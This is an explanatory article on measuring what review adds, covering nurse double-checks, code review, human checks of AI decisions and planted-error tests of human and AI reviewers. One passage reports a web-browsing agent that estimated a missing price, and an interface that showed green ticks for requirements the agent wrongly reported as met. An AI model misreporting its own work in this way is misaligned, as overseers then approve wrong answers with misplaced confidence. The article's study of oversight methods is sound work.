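*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's AI reviewer with others who had not yet started. The maintainers chose when to adopt it, and many used it for only some pull requests or switched it on and off. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the share of each maintainer's pull requests that the AI reviewed each month, and found a similar pattern. The second analysis accounts for uneven use, but not for the possibility that maintainers adopted the AI reviewer when they expected more work.

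When a team removes review in stages, authors may keep the habits they learned under review for some time, so results from the first weeks can understate the effect of removing it. The team should choose an observation period long enough for those habits to fade.

### Using historical records

Old records take the least effort to collect, but they are also the easiest evidence to misread, because people decide which items to review and how closely. They may send risky work to their best reviewers and let trivial work skip review. Reviewed work could then have more defects than unreviewed work even if every review helped. A regression can adjust for recorded features such as task size and type, but not for a manager's unrecorded sense that something looked wrong.

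Selection can also make the lighter process look better. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer. Developers later reversed these changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and the production incident rate was one-fiftieth as high. But the system accepts only changes it predicts are low-risk. If those changes would have done just as well under human review, removing the reviewer made no difference to quality. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present the gap as a causal effect.

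A change in the review rules can provide a better comparison. Meta relaxed its main risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Changes between those limits would have needed a human reviewer before but could qualify for automatic approval afterwards. Comparing defects in that band before and after would remove much of the selection bias, provided that the scoring and the mix of work stayed the same, but Adams and colleagues report only totals for all the changes the system reviewed.

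### How authors react to being checked

Adams and colleagues report that one benefit of code review at Meta is that authors work more carefully when they know peers will examine their changes. Scoring work before and after review misses this benefit, as well as any carelessness that review encourages, because both affect the work before the author submits it.

Korom and colleagues' study of the Kenyan clinics provides some evidence that authors learn from review. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts. These clinicians may have become better at their work, or they may have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Only an independent audit can distinguish between the two explanations.

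Review can also change how much work people submit. Xu and colleagues found that after maintainers adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, pull requests from people rose in the first month, then fell below the level in the comparison group. These pull requests also became smaller, with about a third fewer files changed, while pull requests from automated accounts kept increasing. Defects per pull request could then fall just because each one contained less code. A team should therefore also measure total defects and total useful work.

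Managers who see only the final version may not notice that authors are taking less care. *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* (2026) examines this problem in theory, in a setting where reviewers alter an analyst's report before the analyst's pay is settled. The final record may therefore show little about the analyst's effort. Keeping the submitted versions preserves evidence of that effort.

A team can measure authors' reactions without deceiving anyone by randomly dividing tasks into three batches and telling authors the rule for each before they begin:

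- The team will review every item in the first batch.
- It will review none of the second.
- It will review a random half of the third.

Comparing submitted drafts from the first two batches shows how authors respond to expecting a review. In the third batch, authors' expectations are the same for reviewed and unreviewed items, so comparing the final versions shows what the reviewer adds. The trial should run for more than a few weeks, since authors may behave differently once they are used to the arrangement.

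### When the team cannot withhold review

Releasing unreviewed work would be unacceptable, or illegal, for some drug doses, safety-critical parts and legal filings. In these cases, the team can still score each item before and after its usual review. It can also randomise items between the current review and a stricter one, or plant known errors to test the reviewers. For a true comparison with no review, it can hold back the unreviewed group, have auditors count the defects, and repair them before anyone uses the work.

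Review after release suits work that is easy to undo. At Meta, some authors can release a low-risk code change immediately and have a colleague review it later. The later review shortens the time an unreviewed fault is in use, but it would not help with a payment the recipient has already spent.

If a trial withholds review, the team should start with low-risk items, get any consent needed from the people who could be harmed, and decide in advance what would stop the trial. Auditors should report serious defects for repair as soon as they find them, but still count them in the results. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board examined safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. Investigators had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours.

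The reviewed group needs the same monitoring, because a reviewer can cause harm too. Physicians examined 1,000 of the red alerts in that trial and judged 42 of the AI's responses at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

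## What comparisons of reviewed and unreviewed work have found

Hospital studies have come closest to testing review directly. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it, and researchers have randomly assigned wards and nurses to work with or without that check. Evidence about code review comes mostly from historical records of work where people chose what to review and how closely. Experiments on people who check AI decisions are often randomised, but some don't include unchecked decisions for comparison.

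### Trials of double-checking on hospital wards

Kruse and colleagues (1992) ran a randomised trial on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. One ward double-checked ordinary drugs and then switched to single checks, another did the reverse, and the third double-checked throughout. The trial covered 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. The recorded error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double checks (95% interval 1.69 to 2.55) and 2.98 with single checks (2.45 to 3.51).

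Recorded errors fell by 29%, or one fewer error in about 1,160 doses. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) report in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* that Kruse and colleagues themselves questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically.

The result is also less certain than the intervals suggest. In their review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) note that errors fell on all three wards as the trial went on, perhaps because the nurses knew they were in a study. The trial's analysis also did not account for similarities between doses, such as those given by the same nurse.

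The trial probably missed most errors, because it relied on patient charts and, for some types of error, on voluntary incident reports. Koyama and colleagues cite a usual error rate of 20% to 25% of doses, around 100 times the rates in this trial. Some of that gap may come from different drugs and definitions of an error. But when nurses report only a small fraction of errors, a change in their willingness to report can look like a change in how many they make.

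In a trial of insulin injections, the evidence for double-checking weakened once the analysis allowed for each nurse giving many injections. Modic and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned five hospital units either to double-check insulin or to follow the usual policy, which did not require it. Across 5,238 injections, the odds of an error were 28% lower with double-checking (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.64 to 0.81). After this adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.85 (interval 0.59 to 1.21), which is consistent with no effect.

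Researchers in that trial also counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-checking group but from medical records in the other group. Koyama and colleagues think this probably favoured double-checking, because people tend to under-report their own errors.

*Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* (Bejaimal and Cheung, 2018) summarises a randomised trial in which pairs of emergency physicians cross-checked each other's work. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because there were fewer near misses, so the trial is better evidence that cross-checking catches errors than that it prevents injuries.

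### Simulations of one nurse and two

In a simulation, researchers can count missed errors reliably because they planted the errors themselves. Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a simulated patient a drug that needed either one check or two. Each scenario contained a wrong dose and a wrong drug. In the double-check group, 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% in the single-check group. Everyone in the double-check group caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% in the single-check group.

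These differences are large but imprecise. For the wrong dose, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.90 to 27.74, which just includes 1, or no effect. The groups also handled different drugs, with the double-check group giving insulin and the single-check group giving the sedative midazolam. Nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy. AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), a US government summary, notes that many errors went undetected even with double checks. Two-thirds of the double-check group missed the wrong dose.

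A larger simulation avoids the problem of different drugs. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, and each pair used both single checks and independent double checks. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medications. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to detect an error.

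| Nurses | Errors caught with single checks | Errors caught with independent double checks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Double-checking reduced the share of errors missed from 33.7% to 22.3% and took about five minutes longer per set of medications. The reduction was clear only among experienced nurses; among less experienced nurses, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

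The overall improvement is smaller than simple probability would predict. If each nurse caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were unrelated, two nurses would catch:

1 − (1 − 0.663)² = 88.6%

The pairs caught only 77.7% of the errors. This may be partly because some errors are hard for everyone to catch, so the second nurse tends to miss the same ones as the first. People may also make less effort when they know someone else will check, which psychologists call social loafing. To test for this, the researchers compared nurses working alone with the same nurses acting as first checker in a pair. Less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when they worked alone. A difference that large could cancel out much of what the second checker adds.

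Catch rates on real wards may be lower than in the simulation. The simulation had more than one opportunity to detect an error for every two doses, and inspectors in factories catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rarer.

### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, each nurse verifies the patient, drug and dose against the original order without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, such as by saying "this is five milligrams of morphine." The second nurse then tends to look for agreement. In Douglass and colleagues' simulation, nurses caught both planted errors more often with independent checks than with primed ones.

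Staff may rarely do independent checks even when a rule requires them. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses that needed an independent double check under the hospital's policy. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received one. Another 92.5% received a primed check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and the rest had an incomplete check or none. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. This suggests that primed checks did little to reduce errors, but it can't show whether independent checks would have helped.

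The same hospital left double-checking optional for lower-risk drugs, and nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of those doses. There were 29 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 37 per 100 others, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for nurse, patient and ward characteristics. Nurses may be good at recognising when they need help. But they were also more likely to double-check when they weren't doing two things at once, so the checked doses may have had fewer errors even without the check.

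Approval records usually don't show whether a check was independent. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on whether nurses follow double-checking rules, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that a documented check is not necessarily independent. A similar problem arises in an office when a reviewer reads the author's conclusion before opening the source data.

### What the systematic reviews conclude

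Koyama and colleagues searched for studies of double-checking published up to October 2018 and found 13 that met their criteria. They rated only three as good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking. They read another, Douglass and colleagues' simulation, as finding no significant association. The third measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether double-checking reduces errors or harm.

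The good-quality study with a positive result was observational. Researchers in a Finnish hospital observed 1,058 doses, and nurses double-checked 81% of them. The odds of an error were 56% lower for the double-checked doses, after adjustment for other factors. Nurses decided which doses to double-check, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

A weaker example shows how recordkeeping alone can create such a link. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (Machado, Henrique and colleagues, 2024) examined 452 prescriptions at a Brazilian hospital and found missed doses on 11 of the 260 with a recorded double check (4.2%) and 27 of the 192 without one (14.1%). Missed doses were therefore 70% less common with a recorded double check (a ratio of 0.30), although the paper describes this as a 30% reduction.

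However, both measurements came from paperwork. A nurse's stamp on the prescription counted as a double check, and a dose that nobody had ticked off counted as missed. A nurse too busy to complete the records might leave out both the stamp and the tick. That would make missed doses look more common without a double check, even if every patient had received every dose.

A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, reports Koyama and colleagues' conclusion as a finding that double-checking by nurses "is not an effective intervention". This overstates their conclusion that there was insufficient evidence of a benefit, which doesn't show that there is none. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, a reply from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, accepts that there are few high-quality studies but defends the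 judicious use of independent checks.

Zhao and colleagues still found no high-quality evidence that double-checking reliably improves patient outcomes. Their search ended in November 2024, before the publication of the 82-nurse simulation, which is now the best evidence that independent checks can catch more errors. The simulation did not measure harm either. Koyama and colleagues point out that only about 1% to 4% of medication errors cause harm, so even a large fall in errors might prevent few injuries. A check could still be worthwhile if it stopped rare, catastrophic mistakes, but a trial would need to be extremely large to detect that benefit.

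The people who do the checks are much more confident in them than the evidence justifies. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 94% were convinced of the benefits of double-checking as their unit did it. Yet 28% said it was often a superficial routine, and 45% said two people sometimes made the same mistake. Schwappach and colleagues also describe a hospital where nurses strongly opposed a switch to single checks but welcomed it a year and a half later. Asking reviewers whether their work helps is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

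### Code review and defects after release

The best-known evidence on code review comes from historical records rather than comparable trials. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied records from the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK. Coverage is the share of changes that someone reviewed. Participation is how much reviewers engaged, for example whether they discussed a change or left its author to approve it alone.

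McIntosh and colleagues used regression to relate these measures to the number of defects reported in each component after a release, adjusting for other features such as the component's size and complexity. They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects in a component, and low participation with up to five.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated McIntosh and colleagues' analysis on the original Qt data and then applied it to Google's Chrome browser. Their models predicted the logarithm of the number of defects reported between one release and the next. The predictors included a component's size, its earlier defects, how much its code had changed and how many people had worked on it. The review measures included the number of reviewers, the length of discussions, and the number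 of changes that were self-approved, rushed through or merged without discussion.

The apparent effect of review varied between releases and depended on which predictors the researchers kept. Many of the predictors rise together, since a component that changes often will usually have more authors, more reviews and more discussion. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of such closely related measures, so researchers discard some of them. Krutauz and colleagues followed McIntosh and colleagues in keeping only one predictor from any group with a correlation of 0.7 or more.

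Models without review measures fitted the data at least as well as models that included them. Earlier defects, size and authorship were most strongly related to later defects. Krutauz and colleagues discussed the results with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more of the variation in defects than the traditional measures.

They then used a Bayesian network, which models how all the measures depend on each other, not just how each relates to the final defect count. They found no direct link between review and later defects in either project. Changes without discussion were more common in files with many earlier defects, and those files also had more defects after release.

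This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor makes one thing appear to cause another. Suppose troubled components have six later defects each and stable ones have one, however well they are reviewed. If 60% of poorly reviewed components are troubled, they average four defects each. If only 20% of well-reviewed components are troubled, they average two. Poor review would appear to double the number of defects, although it has no effect in this example.

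The Chrome records used in the replication do not reliably show an effect of code review in either direction, but this does not prove that review is useless. Chrome requires a review of every change, so its data can be used to compare thorough reviews with cursory ones, but not review with no review. Adjusting for earlier defects could also hide a real benefit. If careless review caused many of those defects and reviewers stayed just as careless, the model would attribute some of the effect of careless review to the earlier defects.

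### A company that lost much of its human review

A more recent test comes from the software company that tripled its pull requests while its pool of reviewers grew by half. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

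By April 2026, output per active developer had risen to 2.09 times its early-2025 level, and the load per reviewer had doubled. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored at that point.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
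| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed reviews and handled the extra work by approving more changes without comment.

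Code that received a commented review also took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these pull requests took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes skip detailed human review, and towards the end of the period it began approving some automatically.

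Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests even though so many commented reviews had been lost. If those reviews had been stopping many serious defects, that share should have risen. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and their pull requests by 1.8.

He et al. also measured how often developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of a pull request, comparing AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-labelled pull request. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. They appear to have been busier in general rather than especially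 busy with repairs.

These results have two plausible explanations. The lost reviews may have added little, perhaps because many of their comments were about style or because reviewers dropped the reviews that mattered least. Or automated reviewers may have caught the same faults, in which case human review had been useful but became replaceable. The study can't separate these explanations, because automated review expanded as human review shrank. It compares two mixtures of human and automated review and includes no unreviewed work.

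Alternatively, counting reverts and quick fixes may have missed the damage. Developers revert a change when it causes an obvious problem soon after merging. They are less likely to revert code that is slow, insecure or hard to maintain. The seven-day window is also short, and even the 14-day window that He and colleagues tried would miss slow repairs like those in the Linux kernel.

The test for quick repairs is also limited because it compares AI-labelled changes with others merged in the same month, which faced the same overstretched reviewers. If thinner review let more defects through in both groups, the difference between them could stay at zero. The test is therefore better evidence of whether AI-labelled code needed extra repairs than of whether the lost review mattered.

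He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, which fits the more worrying reading. Those fixes might have repaired faults in new AI-written code, or developers might have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs. The researchers could not tell which without data from the company's issue tracker. AI tools also write more consistent pull request titles than people do, which may have made bug fixes easier to recognise.

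He and colleagues see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that they cannot rule out some decline. They also warn that a decline could build up unnoticed as people examine less of the code. Their caution is justified because the study does not show that the company could have removed human review safely, though it gives managers some reason to doubt that every commented review was essential. A blind audit of changes merged before and after the surge would be a better test, particularly if auditors checked both sets for faults that seldom lead to a revert.

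### People checking AI decisions

When a person approves an AI system's work, the relevant comparison is between the AI with the person and the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that allowed this comparison. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to lose accuracy on decision-making tasks. They also tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but better than the person alone when the person was better.

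The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most used systems much weaker than today's, and the average is a poor guide to how a current model and a person will perform together. A person can still make good AI output worse, because mistaken objections can outweigh repairs in any work with few defects. If an AI answers 93% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong answers improves the result only if they overturn fewer than 3.8% of the right ones.

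*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied a review task in the Los Angeles courts. When a person is sued over a debt and does not respond, the company that now owns the debt can ask for a default judgment. Court staff then check the case against more than a dozen legal requirements, taking four minutes on average.

The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements the researchers checked. Its review therefore caught none of the most serious defects in this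 sample, though six cases are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely.

Worledge and colleagues then trained 66 law students to do the same kind of review and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the relevant parts of the case file. Each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to 10 minutes on each. Accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, and the students took 26% less time. The table shows the results as catch rates and false rejection rates, based on 204 case reviews in each group.

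| Kind of defect | Defective cases | Catch rate, unaided | Catch rate, with AI | False rejection rate, unaided | False rejection rate, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Needs an amended complaint | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

The rise in the catch rate for the most serious defects is a difference of one case, nine out of 11 instead of eight. The fall in false rejections is based on many more cases. Of the 193 cases with no such defect, students would have wrongly rejected about 35 without help and about 17 with the assistant. Much of the benefit therefore came from fewer false rejections.

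The time limit may have exaggerated how much the assistant improved catch rates. When a student ran out of time, the software marked any unfinished requirements as satisfied. Unaided students worked more slowly, so they may have passed more defects this way. In other respects, the study may understate how much the assistant could help the court, since even the unaided students had a checklist and more than twice as much time as court staff.

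The experiment shows that an AI assistant can improve human review, but it had no randomly assigned group without a human reviewer. Worledge and colleagues did score the assistant's own recommendations on the same cases, which gives a rough idea of how much the students added. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for unaided students, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant.

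Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, unlike the average pattern in the earlier experiments. They corrected most of its mistakes but also accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students had answered correctly. Their advantage of about one percentage point over the assistant alone was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the human check improved on the AI's decisions.

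## Planting known errors to see what reviewers catch

Auditors have to work out which items were defective. A team that plants the errors itself already knows, so it can measure a reviewer's catch rate on a modest number of items. It can also run this test on work that it could never release unreviewed. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the kinds of defect that have escaped review before, and note how common each kind is among all known defects.
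2. Write errors of each kind at several levels of severity, and have a second person confirm that each one is a real defect.
3. Insert each error into a copy of a sound item, and correct anything else in the copy that would give it away.
4. Mix the altered copies with sound items in the ordinary queue.
5. Record whether the reviewer identified each planted error, and how often the reviewer objected to sound items.
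6. Keep a register of the altered copies, block them from release, and account for every one before closing the test.

Defects that got past earlier reviews show where a review is weak, but they are the hardest for reviewers to catch, so a test made only of them would understate the catch rate. The mix of defects also affects the result. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong figures and 30% of missing caveats. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 60%. If four-fifths of the defects in ordinary work are wrong figures and the rest are missing caveats, the true rate is 78%. The team should weight the results by how common each kind of defect is in ordinary work.

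Step 3 matters because a planted error can leave traces. Lijo planted wrong figures in financial briefs for an AI reviewer to check. One kind of error replaced a figure with another company's, so the same number appeared twice in the brief. The reviewer caught 89% of these, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

In step 5, rejecting an altered item for a reason unrelated to the planted error doesn't count as a catch. Objections to "sound" items also need checking, since those items may contain natural defects that nobody noticed.

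*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) shows how to run such a test inside a working service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into a hospital's breast-screening queue. They gave each one a fictitious name and number and a suitable history, and kept them all out of the official records. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but they learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None said they had recognised a planted case.

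Adding complete old items, as Evans and colleagues did, is safer than planting errors in work that someone is waiting for. If a team does alter live work, it should copy the reviewer's corrections of any real errors into the stored original and release that version.

As with audits, small tests give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 58% to 92%.

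### Errors planted in research papers for AI reviewers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The reviewers were all AI systems, so the results are not evidence about human reviewers. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

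All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the study's preregistration and a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would then ask whether the researchers had reported only the results that suited them, but no system raised the question. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong number because the reviewer has to know what should have been there.

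Litvak's first set of errors was so easy to spot that the AI systems found almost all of them. Making the test harder required deleting text as well as changing it. A team should try its planted errors on a few reviewers first, because errors that every reviewer catches can't be used to tell reviewers apart.

The study did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 of the planted errors, but nobody checked whether its other comments were right. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, which may explain some of their advantage.

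Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms. They made four copies each of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. They left one copy clean and usually planted four errors in each of the other three, one of each type. They tested twelve AI reviewers on the resulting 357 errors. The table shows the average share of errors found, leaving out the reviewers that found almost nothing.

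| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citation | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Inconsistent numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Citation errors were the hardest to find. A reader can tell from the paper alone that percentages add up to more than 100, but often has to open a cited source to find that the paper misdescribes it. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built to retrieve and read cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system in the main comparison found more than 27%. In machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned the literature better, retrieval gave no clear advantage.

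More serious errors were not always easier to find. Among general errors, "subtle" ones included typos and "clear" ones included conflicts between a paper's methods and its results. The AI reviewers found more of the subtle errors than the clear ones in both fields. A team should therefore report catch rates by severity, since a reviewer who finds every typo can have a high overall catch rate while missing serious errors.

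For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean copies were clearly false. This figure is a share of objections, not a false rejection rate. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems.

Telling reviewers what to look for changes the result. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee report. With a longer prompt that named the four types of error, it found 68.9%, but the share of its objections that were false rose from 8.7% to 17.1%. Reviewers in a test should get the same instructions as in their ordinary work.

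### What people caught

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) tested 172 nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians from the geriatric department of a Swiss hospital. Working in pairs, the participants prepared a dose of morphine for a mannequin. The researchers had hidden four errors in the room, based on incidents reported in the same department.

| Planted error | All 86 pairs | 62 pairs of nurses and assistants | 24 pairs of physicians |
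|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's wristband did not match the record | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| Wrong strength or form of the drug | 55% | 56% | 50% |
| Expired drug | 63% | 69% | 46% |
| Recorded allergy to opioids | 55% | 47% | 75% |

These are catch rates for pairs, so individuals working alone might well have caught fewer. Hospital policy required an independent double check for opioids, but the typical pair completed only one of the seven parts of that check. The physicians did better on allergies, and the nurses and assistants did better on expiry dates. This suggests that a mixed pair might catch more than either kind, but the study included no mixed pairs. The staff knew they were in a training exercise, so they may have been more alert than on an ordinary shift.

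Researchers can run a similar test without planting errors if they already know which items are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all from a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people checking those attempts noticed.

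For the last study, the researchers designed an interface to make errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Each participant judged four of the agent's answers with the new interface and four with a version of the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
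| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence (out of 7) when approving a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the table follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The new interface did not raise the catch rate, and the small gain in accuracy came from fewer false rejections. But people were more confident, and the increase was largest when they approved a wrong answer, possibly because the interface relied on the agent's own account of its work and showed a green tick for requirements the agent had wrongly reported as met. The study is too small to rule out a real improvement.

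### How planted errors differ from natural ones

A reviewer who catches planted errors may miss natural ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five language models on 100 small code changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests that fixed bugs. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

That gap probably exaggerates the difference between planted and real bugs. The planted changes had a median of five lines and the real ones 117, so the real bugs had far more code around them. The answer key for the real pull requests was also crude. A program marked any code that a fix removed or changed as a bug, although the fixes also included tidying and reformatting. On a separate benchmark of 50 real pull requests, where people had written the expected comments, the same model scored 0.364. That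 is much better than 0.066, but less than half its score on planted bugs.

The difference also matters when a team uses planted errors to estimate how many natural defects remain. The usual calculation is:

natural defects present = natural defects found ÷ catch rate for planted errors

If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors and also find 12 natural defects, dividing 12 by the 80% catch rate gives an estimate of 15 natural defects, with three still unfound. But if natural defects are harder to find and reviewers catch only 40% of them, there were 30, and 18 remain.

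One remedy is to plant real defects. A team can reuse the original version of an item that someone later fixed, if the reviewers haven't seen it. Evans and colleagues used real cancers, including some that radiologists had missed a year or two before another screening found them. For AI reviewers, the defects should come from private or very recent work, which is unlikely to be in their training data.

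### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the best-known experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

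Evans and colleagues found a similar pattern among radiologists. Cancers made up about 1% of cases in the hospital's queue, including the planted ones, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the 100 planted mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the queue. The later session was also obviously an experiment, but people might be expected to take more care over what they believe are real patients, which would make the difference in miss rates smaller.

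Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to decide that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not consistently change. The shifts were larger in smaller studies, so the average effect is probably somewhat overstated. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute missed targets to people's attention drifting during long searches in which they find little.

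A test in which half of the items contain an error will overstate the catch rate for work in which only 1% do. The planted errors should therefore be rare too, which makes testing slow. If a team plants errors in 1% of items, it needs a queue of 10,000 items to test 100 errors. A team that can't wait that long can plant errors more often, but should treat the measured catch rate as an upper estimate.

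Planting errors can also make reviewers better at finding them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 81 people search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 extra displays that always contained a target, which was the same letter in 80% of them. In the ordinary displays, people found that letter 78.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% without the extra displays. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been due to chance. In another experiment, a letter that never appeared in the extra displays got no benefit.

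These were simple letters, and reviewers of complex work may generalise more. But the results suggest that planting wrong dates could make reviewers look harder for wrong dates without helping them find other errors, and that a catch rate measured during the test may fall once the planting stops.

Airports avoid that problem by testing screeners continuously. Becker and colleagues describe a system that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. When a screener spots one, the system immediately identifies it as artificial. US screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

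Becker and colleagues recommend telling reviewers immediately about planted errors they missed, because this improves detection. For a one-off measurement, though, it is better to wait until the end, so that the feedback doesn't train the people being tested. Feedback on every decision may do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that it was associated with a larger rarity effect. Their explanation is that nearly all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

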